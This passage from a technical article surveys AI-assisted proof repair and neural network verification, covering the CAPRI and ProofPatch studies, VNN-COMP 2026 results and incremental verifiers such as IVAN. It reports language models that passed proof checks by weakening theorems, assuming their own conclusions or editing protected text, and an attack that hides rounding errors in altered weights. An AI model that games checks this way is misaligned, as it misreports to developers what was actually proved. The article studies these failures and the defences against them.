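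The repair needed a lot of supervision. Between 22 April and 3 May 2026, Wang sent 415 prompts to Codex, which was active for 59.3 hours. In that time, the project gained 13,340 lines and lost 3,557. People had already spent more than a year preparing the new version, including proofs of several of its functions.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. On 1 May, an audit compared the theorem's assumptions with the conditions in the C program's specification and found that the specification still included the old invariant. The proof about the C code therefore still excluded the programs that the update was for. Codex had not added the invariant, which was left over from the original proof. Every file had compiled, and nothing in Rocq's output pointed to the problem.

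### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

An agent can also introduce such a problem itself. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, gave a language model twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle projects. They tried five workflows three times on each proof, 180 runs in all. Isabelle accepted the final file in 144 runs. Of these, 138 were valid repairs, and in the other six the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone.

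In one of the six cases, the model added the conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, which made the proof trivial. In the other five, it deleted parts of the surrounding file that it had been instructed to leave intact.

Isabelle worked correctly in all of these cases. A proof assistant checks whether the proofs in a file establish the statements in that file. It does not compare the file with an earlier version, and it cannot tell whether a theorem is the one the developer wanted. The kernel protects against invalid proofs of a given statement, but when a model can also edit the statement, somebody has to check separately that the statement is still the same.

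All six cases were among the 69 accepted files from workflows in which the model could edit the whole file and try up to four times, stopping as soon as Isabelle accepted a file. With the same freedom to edit but only one attempt, the model produced 46 accepted files, all valid. Retrying until a file passes may favour such shortcuts, because a changed theorem can be easier to prove than the original. The evidence is thin, though, because all six cases came from two of the twelve tasks.

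Agents can also make subtler mistakes of this kind. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent stated assumptions about a constant before defining it, so the assumptions applied to any term. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, and therefore any theorem. The proofs didn't rely on this, and a review found the error. In a later round, the agent correctly updated a changed definition and adapted the proof that depended on it.

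### How a theorem drifts over many edits

Small changes can add up over a long project. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) examine a proof about a controller for two connected water tanks. The project started with nine files and ten unfinished proofs. With ChatGPT's help, it grew to sixteen files and about 6,250 lines. Isabelle accepted all of it, with no proofs missing.

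The researchers then compared the result with the original outline and found that 16 of its 100 definitions and theorems had changed in substance. The worst change was to the main theorem:

| | Assumes | Concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended theorem | valid parameters; a run of the controlled system | no overflow, settling, stable tracking, availability |
| Theorem after the edits | valid parameters; settling, stable tracking, availability | no overflow, settling, stable tracking, availability |

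The later version assumes three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove. It kept its name and place in the project, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for the original. Another edit changed "below capacity" to "at or below capacity" in the safety requirement, which removed the safety margin at the top of the tank.

Some of the sixteen changes were improvements, because the outline had left several terms undefined and a few proofs needed extra conditions. A simple rule against changing definitions would have blocked these too. The problem was that nobody had decided whether to allow each change.

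### Edit contracts

Woodcock and colleagues propose an edit contract, a file that a program can read and enforce. It specifies the region that the model may edit and the theorem that must remain. It also bans commands such as `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof. A separate checker compares the new files with the old ones and requires everything outside the permitted region to match byte for byte. CAPRI accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the files and the checker finds no breach. Even harmless reformatting outside the region counts as a breach, because an exact rule is easier to check than a judgement about which changes are minor.

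A stricter option is to show the model only the body of the proof and let it return only a replacement. The model then has no way to edit the theorem, its assumptions or the definitions. The five workflows in the CAPRI experiment compare as follows, with 36 runs each:

| Attempts | Isabelle's error message | What the model could edit | Valid repairs | Accepted files with protected text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
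| 1 | never given | whole file | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | given at the start | whole file | 24 | 0 |
| up to 4 | given at the start | whole file | 31 | 3 |
| up to 4 | given after a failure | whole file | 32 | 3 |
| up to 4 | given at the start | proof body only | 29 | 0 |

With the model restricted to the proof body, two fewer of the 36 repairs succeeded than with the matching whole-file workflow, a difference small enough to be chance. The restriction also took slightly more requests to the model, 64 instead of 57. These drawbacks seem small given that it rules out this kind of failure, but twelve tasks from the researchers' own projects can't establish how large they would be elsewhere.

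The restriction rules out some legitimate repairs, since a proof may need a new helper lemma or a corrected definition. The CertiGC repair, for example, could not have succeeded by changing only proof bodies, because the invariant had to change. In such cases, Woodcock and colleagues have the developer write a wider contract that names the additional changes, so that somebody has to approve them.

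Changes to definitions can also break existing proofs. *Event-B Agent* (2026) uses a language model to repair formal models of systems together with their proofs, and it reruns every proof after each change to the formal model. This catches broken proofs, but it can't show whether the changed model still describes the intended system.

Woodcock and colleagues used contracts to rebuild the water-tank proof within its original nine files, and they finished all ten missing proofs. In the main theorem, the four requirements now follow from a list of conditions on how the controlled system behaves over time, instead of being assumed directly. They have not yet proved that the system always meets those conditions, and they recorded this as a separate open task rather than as an assumption of the theorem.

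### When a definition changes and nothing breaks

A theorem's meaning can change even if nobody edits its text, because it depends on definitions elsewhere. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function, clamp, that moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. Somebody changes the definition from max(lo, min(hi, x)) to min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two agree whenever lo is at most hi, but can differ otherwise. With lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. In the paper's example file, every proof still compiles after the change, and the theorems that mention clamp look the same.

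ProofPatch, a Lean tool, records which statements a person has reviewed. For each one, it stores a fingerprint of the statement in the form the kernel checks, and of every project definition it depends on. If any of these changes and Lean can't confirm that the change is harmless, the tool sends the statement back for review. A reviewer can also lock a statement or definition, and the tool then blocks any update that changes it.

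Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of successive versions of files from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. They treated every theorem in the earlier versions as reviewed, which gave 12,898 reviews, and the tool sent back 118 of them. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of those 118 and sent back 54 others needlessly.

The researchers also ran a language-model agent 344 times on proof tasks, and the tool never accepted a file with a changed locked statement or a missing proof. In some of these tasks, the agent had to prove statements that the researchers had altered, mostly to make them false. In 100 such runs with an ordinary prompt, the agent usually declined, but five times it returned a file that changed the statement or left the proof missing. With a prompt that forbade giving up, it did this in eight of 100 runs.

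ProofPatch can preserve a reviewer's judgement, but a person still has to make it. Che and colleagues also tried to detect wrong statements automatically, by searching for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and assumptions that the proof didn't need. These checks found only 5 to 8% of the wrong statements in a set of 1,527 that people had labelled as right or wrong. Most of the wrong statements they missed were true and consistent, but didn't match what the author had meant.

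## What verifying a single network version costs today

A neural network has no proof script to repair. Reusing work from verifying an old version makes sense only if it takes less time than running the verifier afresh. A fresh run takes a couple of seconds per property for some small networks, but no verifier can finish one for large language models.

### Why exact verification is hard

Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

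The hardness argument turns any such list into a network. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, built this way with one hidden layer and two outputs. A construction of the same size goes as follows, with each variable as an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

1. For the clause above, let s = a + (1 − b) + c. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, s is 0 when the clause is false and at least 1 when it is true. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − s) therefore gives 1 for a false clause and 0 for a true one.
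2. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. An input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. The second output, y₂, adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

A 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses can be encoded as a network with only c + 2v hidden neurons. The property to prove is that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A counterexample is an assignment of the variables that satisfies every clause, and a proof shows that no such assignment exists. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

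NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 of the benchmark's formulas, which have up to 100 variables, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. Two networks of the same size can also differ enormously in difficulty, because the computation needed for exact analysis depends on how many neurons are unstable (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, *NNV3*, 2026).

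### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

For each unstable neuron, α,β-CROWN bounds the ReLU curve with one straight line above it and one below. It combines these lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the input. The minimum or maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, and most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

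The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. For an unstable neuron, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), so the verifier can choose the slope. In the earlier two-neuron network, z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and the output is y = h₁ + h₂, so the lines give the lower bound y ≥ α₁x − α₂x. For x between −1 and 1, slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −1, while equal slopes give 0, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, improving them in small steps much as training improves weights.

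The β lets the verifier use the constraint that a split adds. Suppose in the case x ≥ 0 the verifier has reduced the output to the function x. Its minimum over the whole interval from −1 to 1 is −1, although x can't be negative in this case. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting βx never raises the function where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of x − βx over the whole interval is still a valid lower bound for the case. Setting β to 1 raises that bound from −1 to 0.

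Since α and β are numbers to tune, the GPU can bound many cases at once without calling a slower optimisation program for each. α,β-CROWN also adds inequalities that tighten the bounds further, and it uses an exact integer-programming solver on some smaller networks. Its developers added the Clip-and-Verify method in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method can more than halve the time needed to prove that a neural controller is stable.

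### The 2026 competition

The 2026 contest had 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds for classifying sentences to an average of 20 minutes for a large image classifier and an hour for an aerospace benchmark. The overall average limit was just under two and a half minutes. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and the leading ones used a single GPU with 24 GB of memory.

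α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The next three tools were Vibecheck with 3,108, PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances in the extended track.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much the harder techniques contribute. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the leader, but only 544 proofs.

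Verification has become much faster on the older benchmarks. When researchers first verified the ten ACAS Xu properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Reusing old proofs would therefore save little time on a network this small.

The 94% applies to instances chosen for a contest, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a developer's own network will verify. Some proposers made the contest harder by removing instances that a basic method could prove, but they also chose networks and input ranges that verifiers could plausibly handle. Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 77 involved two small vision transformers, and most of the others involved image classifiers, including some trained to be easier to verify.

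### Why parameter counts mislead

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the largest were not the hardest:

| Benchmark | Largest network, in parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Image generator with a checking network | 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
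| Two-level lattice networks | 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

If only a few inputs can vary, or if the inputs vary only slightly, most neurons keep the same sign and the network is close to linear over the input set. The image generator takes one distance and four noise values, each within a small range. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

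The vision transformers are much smaller than practical ones. They have two or three layers with three attention heads and a simpler substitute for one standard component, and they reach about 60% accuracy on a ten-class task. Each colour value could change by only one step out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN timed out on more than a third of the instances.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of unstable neurons directly by rewriting a network to have more of them while computing exactly the same function. This makes the same property harder to prove. A developer can therefore estimate how much computation verifying an update will take by counting unstable neurons over the specified inputs, while the number of weights is a poor guide.

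Memory use still depends on network size. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues address this by dividing one verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones. On seven networks and 140 properties, their method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers.

### The distance to language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification to check how closely a simpler, more interpretable network reproduces what happens at a given layer of a language model. They applied it to GPT-2, released in 2019, and to newer models with one to two billion parameters. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole model of this kind, so the paper treats each layer separately, starting from a set built around the values that reworded sentences produced there. The resulting guarantees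 don't combine into one that covers the whole path from the text to the model's answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise certifies properties of the attention in GPT-2's first two layers.

GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers.

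Lipschitz certification scales much better. It computes a constant L that limits how fast a classifier's outputs can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L times the permitted input change, the classification can't change. This check takes milliseconds, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) cites recent work that applies it to models with billions of parameters. But it proves only that small numerical changes to the input don't change the classification. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such constants are poorly suited to language models, because text consists of discrete symbols and the bounds become looser with every layer.

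Even a faster verifier would need a formal specification, which for a language model has to define a set of texts and a requirement on the outputs. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out, proving a claim about every text in a set is feasible only if the set has a compact description, such as a pattern that all its members fit. "All texts of up to n tokens" is a precise set, but a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every member. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Requirements such as "gives no harmful medical advice" have no accepted formal definition.

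The competition's one language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids both difficulties by verifying a much smaller network. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The specification is a box around those lists, and the verifier checks whether a network with 128 hidden neurons gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found the property false in 662 of them. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

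### When the verifier is wrong

The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools still lost points for wrong answers. Agate, one of the eight, made 955 of the errors, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. α,β-CROWN made its only error on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

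These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT came tenth overall and made ten known errors on other benchmarks. The proposers had already removed the vision transformer instances with easily found counterexamples, and no tool found a counterexample in the rest, so it is unknown whether ACT's proofs were all correct.

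Rounding is a separate problem that can affect even a bug-free verifier. Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier calculates in exact arithmetic, and its proofs assume that the network does too. On ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice.

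An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding error a serious problem. Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. On a real computer, rounding errors from the large numbers obscure the small differences between classes. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently, and a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network had 370 such cases. Accuracy barely changed, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the alteration. This matters for anyone who accepts updated weights from an untrusted source.

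Murray accounts for rounding by calculating how far it could move the outputs and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program applies it. The extra requirement ruled out few certificates except on CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, where the rounding is explicit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11%, the wrong one on 3% and no verdict on the rest.

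### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check unless the verifier also outputs its proof.

For ReLU networks, such a proof can be a list of cases with a short calculation for each. Once every neuron's sign is fixed, a counterexample must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. By the Farkas lemma, if no solution exists, some weighted sum of the inequalities gives an obvious contradiction. In the case x ≥ 0, the two-neuron network outputs x. A counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 would need x ≤ 1 and −x < −1.5, and adding these gives 0 < −0.5. The verifier records the weights, here 1 and 1, and the checker only has to multiply and add.

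Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a certified checker for proofs of this kind produced by Marabou, another verifier. A bug in Marabou can then cause the checker to reject a proof, but not to accept a false one. However, a proof may contain as many cases as the search did, and proofs about exact arithmetic don't solve the rounding problem. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, although Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

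### A verifier written by an AI system

Checkable proofs would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Vibecheck solved 98% as many regular instances as α,β-CROWN, the organisers recorded no wrong results for it, and it had the highest score on SoundnessBench.

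The two months don't include the years of research behind the methods. Vibecheck combines published techniques, including α,β-CROWN's slope optimisation, and many of the benchmarks were public from earlier contests. Its makers are experts. VNN-COMP lists Bak as one of its general chairs, and the pair worked on another entry, nnenum, which came eleventh with 58 errors. nnenum runs without a GPU, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that expertise alone doesn't explain Vibecheck's result.

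An expert with a coding agent now seems able to build a competitive verifier in a couple of months. This should also make it easier to build verifiers for new kinds of network, or ones that reuse old proofs. Trusting the result is harder. A clean record on a few thousand instances is good evidence, but α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also had strong records when Zhou and colleagues found that both relied on the same faulty library code. If Vibecheck produced proofs that a small trusted checker could verify, users could rely on its answers without trusting the code Claude wrote.

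## Reusing the old network's proof

A branch-and-bound proof with n splits takes 2n + 1 bound computations, and n of those fail, showing only that a split is necessary. If the network changes slightly, the same computations will probably fail again, so a verifier can skip them by starting from the stored splits.

Ugare and colleagues built the incremental verifier IVAN on this idea. It takes the old network, a new network with the same architecture but different weights, and a property it has already checked on the old one.

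### How IVAN reuses a tree of splits

IVAN stores the old proof as a tree whose root is the whole problem. Each split divides a case into two branches, one where some neuron's input is zero or more and one where it is negative. The leaves are the cases the verifier proved, and the other nodes are the cases it had to split.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and four ReLU neurons, r₁ to r₄. The property is that the output plus 14 never falls below zero. On the old network, the first lower bound is −7, which doesn't prove the property, so the verifier splits on r₁. Both halves need another split, and one of the four resulting cases needs one more. The finished tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves, and took nine calls to the analyser, the part of the verifier that computes a bound for one case.

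Verifying the new network from scratch also takes nine calls and produces the same tree. IVAN can instead start at the five leaves. All of them pass with the new weights, so the proof takes five calls and no new splits.

Some of the old splits may have achieved little, so IVAN scores each one. A good split improves the bound in both halves, so the score is the smaller of the two improvements. Suppose the bound is −7 before a split, and the two halves have bounds of −6.5 and −2. The improvements are 0.5 and 5, so the score is 0.5. If the verifier split on the same neuron in several places, IVAN averages the scores.

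IVAN uses these scores in two ways. When it needs a new split, it ranks the candidate neurons by

α · (usual heuristic score) + (1 − α) · (old score − θ),

where α sets how much weight the usual heuristic gets and θ is a threshold that separates good splits from poor ones. IVAN also prunes the tree by removing splits that scored θ or less.

In the example, r₁ was a poor first split. Each half has its own subtree, and IVAN can keep only one. It keeps the subtree of the half whose bound moved least, because that half most resembles the unsplit problem, and attaches that subtree directly to the root. This leaves five nodes, three of them leaves, and the new proof takes three calls.

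| Method | Analyser calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start at the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| From scratch, with old scores guiding the splits | 5 | 2 |
| Start at the leaves of the pruned tree | 3 | 0 |

The pruned tree still covers every input. The three remaining leaves originally covered only one half of the r₁ split, and once IVAN drops the condition on r₁, they cover both halves. This makes each leaf a larger case and so harder to prove, but in this example the analyser still proves all three.

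### Why a bad guess costs only time

IVAN uses the old tree only to choose which cases to check first. The analyser computes every bound with the new weights, so the new proof doesn't depend on anything proved about the old network. Each split divides the inputs by whether a neuron's pre-activation value is negative, so every input belongs to some leaf whatever the weights are. If the analyser proves the property for every leaf, the property holds for the new network.

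If IVAN can't prove a leaf, it splits that leaf further, as ordinary branch and bound would. IVAN is therefore sound and complete whenever its underlying verifier is.

A poor starting tree can still waste a lot of time. If the new network is so much easier to verify than the old one that a single bound at the root would prove the property, a fresh run would need one call. A run from the five old leaves would need five, because IVAN doesn't merge cases after the new proof has started. Pruning can also remove a split that the new network needs, and IVAN then has to make that split again in several places.

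### How far the last layer can move

Ugare and colleagues also calculated how much change a stored tree can absorb if only the last layer's weights change. The old tree is certain to work for the new network if it worked for the old one and

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖₂ · η).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the maximum size of the weight change. To measure a change, square the amount by which each weight moves, add up the squares and take the square root.
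- C is a vector that expresses the property, which requires CᵀY ≥ 0 for every output vector Y. If the property is that the first of two classes scores at least as high as the second, C is (1, −1) and its length ‖C‖₂ is √2.
- LB is the lowest value of CᵀY that the analyser's bounds allow in any leaf of the tree. It is the margin by which the old proof succeeded.
- η is the greatest length that the vector of values entering the last layer can have, again according to the analyser's bounds.

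A weight change of size δ can move the output vector by at most δ · η, which moves CᵀY by at most ‖C‖₂ · δ · η. If that bound is no more than the margin, CᵀY can't fall below zero.

With a margin of 0.5, ‖C‖₂ = √2 and η = 10, the limit is 0.5 / 14.1, or about 0.035. The limit covers the change in all the weights together. A last layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs has 2,560 weights, and if they all move by the same amount, each can move by only about 0.0007.

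The margin comes from the worst leaf, so a single leaf that the analyser only just proved can bring the limit close to zero. If a change exceeds the limit, IVAN may have to split some leaves further, but the tree can still be useful and the network may still be safe.

The theorem also shows that, within the limit, a tree that failed on the old network fails on the new one. If a change is small enough for this to hold for every intermediate tree of the old search, a fresh run has to repeat the whole search, and starting at the leaves avoids all the failed calls. The speed-up is then the number of nodes divided by the number of leaves, which is 9/5 in the example and always less than 2. Larger gains have to come from pruning and better splits, or from cases where a fresh run would have built a bigger tree than the old one.

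### What IVAN saved

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on ACAS Xu and on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons. The classifiers recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They updated the networks by rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers (quantisation), which lets a network run on cheaper hardware. They then compared IVAN with a verifier that used the same bounds but started from scratch. IVAN's geometric mean speed-up was 2.4 times for the image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu.

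The total time saved on each classifier varied widely. The table gives the total time from scratch divided by the total time with reuse, so a number below 1 is a slowdown:

| Classifier | Old leaves only, 16-bit | Old leaves only, 8-bit | Full IVAN, 16-bit | Full IVAN, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 1.07 | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 1.27 | 3.09 | 1.71 |
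| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 1.15 | 3.21 | 1.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and IVAN's speedup was smaller at 8 bits on every network. On the wide CIFAR-10 classifier, starting verification at the old leaves without pruning them took a third longer than verifying from scratch.

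Most of the savings came from a few hard instances. For the first network in the table at 16 bits, 83 instances had speed-ups below 1.2 times, but they took only 16 seconds in total. Another instance took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, a speed-up of 43 times, because pruning had cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28. A developer whose properties are all easy would therefore save little time.

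The image-classifier baseline ran on a 64-core processor and solved a separate optimisation problem for every bound. α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once on a GPU, so avoiding a few hundred calls might save much less time. The experiments don't show how much a stored tree would speed up a verifier this fast.

### Quantisation is not fine-tuning

Ugare and colleagues list fine-tuning among the reasons for incremental verification, but they tested quantisation and random noise instead. With every weight perturbed by 2%, IVAN was faster than starting from scratch on all five classifiers, with speedups of 1.29 to 1.97 times. At 5%, it took almost twice as long as starting from scratch on one of them. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the old tree no longer resembled the one needed to verify the new network.

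The IVAN paper argues that 2% noise on every weight already alters a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. That may be true of the size of the change, but its direction matters too. Rounding errors and random noise are unrelated to the task, so they partly cancel out. Fine-tuning moves the weights together to change the outputs, which could change which neurons are worth splitting on even if each weight moves very little. IVAN would still be sound, but these tests don't show how fast it would be on fine-tuned networks.

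An update may also break a property that used to hold. The fastest way to discover this is to start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive, an incremental verifier that Zhang, Bandara and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the old proof to order the cases this way. They tested it on 1,445 instances from MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It was clearly faster than IVAN where the new network had a counterexample and about equally fast where the property held. When the property holds, the order makes little difference because a proof has to cover every case.

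### Following a network while it trains

Wei and Liu (2021) studied real training updates in an earlier paper, *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. They consider a robot that works beside people while its network keeps learning. The network predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three, and the specification requires the predicted speeds and accelerations to stay within fixed limits. The robot must verify the network after every update, before using the next prediction.

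Wei and Liu's verifier divides the input set into smaller boxes instead of splitting on neurons. After an update, it keeps the same boxes and recomputes only the bounds. To avoid recomputing the bounds at every step, it replaces each weight with an interval around its current value and verifies this interval network. The result remains valid as long as every weight stays inside its interval.

In the two-neuron network from earlier, the output must not exceed 1.5. Its second neuron computes z₂ = −x, and fine-tuning changed the weight from −1 to −1.1. Suppose the verifier had used the interval from −1.2 to −0.8 instead of −1. The output would still be at most 1 for x ≥ 0, where z₂ is never positive, and at most 1.2 for x < 0. The property therefore holds for every weight in the interval, and the change to −1.1 needs no new proof. Wider intervals cover more updates but make the bounds looser.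 Later work instead certifies a region of permitted weights first and then keeps training inside it.

When only the last layer changes, the verifier can also store the bounds for the layers before it and recompute just the last step. Wei and Liu measured the average time per update on a four-layer network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer:

| What training changed | Method | Seconds | Input set verified |
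|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | from scratch | 11.55 | 93.70% |
| All layers | old division | 3.90 | 93.67% |
| All layers | old division and weight intervals | 0.43 | 93.14% |
| Last layer only | from scratch | 11.40 | 94.38% |
| Last layer only | all three methods | 0.12 | 93.67% |

These gains are much larger than IVAN's, but the result is weaker. The verifier reached a limit on computation and stopped before it had covered the whole input set. Wei and Liu estimated from random samples that about 6% of the set remained unproved, with or without reuse, so a robot has no guarantee on those inputs.

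Each update was also tiny, a single training step with a learning rate of 0.001, and the methods that rely on tolerating change gained less when Wei and Liu made the changes larger. Checking every step makes sense for a robot that uses every version. For a developer who trains for a thousand steps and deploys only the final network, checking every step at 0.43 seconds each would take about seven minutes, whereas verifying the final network from scratch would take about 12 seconds.

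### Why learned conflicts don't carry over

A verifier can store conflicts as well as splits. A conflict is a combination of active and inactive neurons that can't occur together with a violation of the property. The verifier finds one when it proves that a case contains no counterexample, and in a later search it can skip any case that includes that combination.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues added conflict reuse to the verifier Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). One task was to find how much change to an image an MNIST classifier can tolerate, which takes a series of queries with larger and smaller limits on the change. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. In another task, from a project to verify a neural controller for docking spacecraft, the verifier split hard input sets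 into smaller ones and reused the conflicts on them. This was 1.92 times faster than discarding the conflicts.

All of these queries concerned one fixed network. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reuse is sound if the network is the same, the new input set lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old one. This holds because any counterexample to the new query would also be a counterexample to the old one, and the verifier has already ruled those out.

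This argument fails as soon as a weight changes. In the original two-neuron network, the verifier proved that no input with x < 0 violates the limit of 1.5, so it could store "the first neuron is inactive" as a conflict. If training then changes the second weight to −1.6, x = −1 becomes a counterexample. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip the case containing x = −1 and report a false proof.

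A stored split is safe to reuse after an update because it only affects how the problem is divided. A conflict is a claim about the old weights, so it has to be proved again for the new ones. That means bounding the case with the new weights, which is what IVAN does at each leaf, so storing conflicts would save no work unless a faster check could confirm them.

General-purpose logic solvers have the same limitation. SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can reuse earlier results when a user adds or removes constraints. Ugare and colleagues point out that a weight update instead changes the numbers inside existing constraints. They also tried starting the commercial optimiser Gurobi from its old solutions, but saw no significant speed-up.

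### Templates: one proof for many queries

Some properties require hundreds of similar proofs. To show that no 2 × 2 patch can change how a network classifies an MNIST image of 28 × 28 pixels, the verifier has to check 729 positions of the patch. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, prove a more general statement once and use it for most of the positions. The method works as follows:

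1. The verifier searches for the largest small change to all pixels at once that it can prove harmless.
2. At a chosen layer, it records the range of values that each neuron can take under this change. Together these ranges form a box.
3. It scales the box until it can prove that the remaining layers give the right class for every point inside. This box is the template.
4. For each patch position, it computes the ranges up to the chosen layer. If they all lie inside the template, the proof for that position is finished. Otherwise the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

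The method is sound because the verifier has already proved the template safe. As with IVAN, a badly chosen template only wastes time.

A patch can fit inside a template built from much smaller pixel changes, even if it turns a black pixel white. Later layers depend less on individual pixels, and the ranges of different queries become more alike. On one five-layer MNIST classifier, 61% of randomly chosen patches fitted inside the template's box after the first layer and 83% after the fifth.

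On a seven-layer MNIST classifier, the template covered 94% of the patches, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same shape, it covered only 34%. Across all the networks, patch verification became 1.2 to 2 times faster. Verifying small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness became 1.6 to 2.9 times faster.

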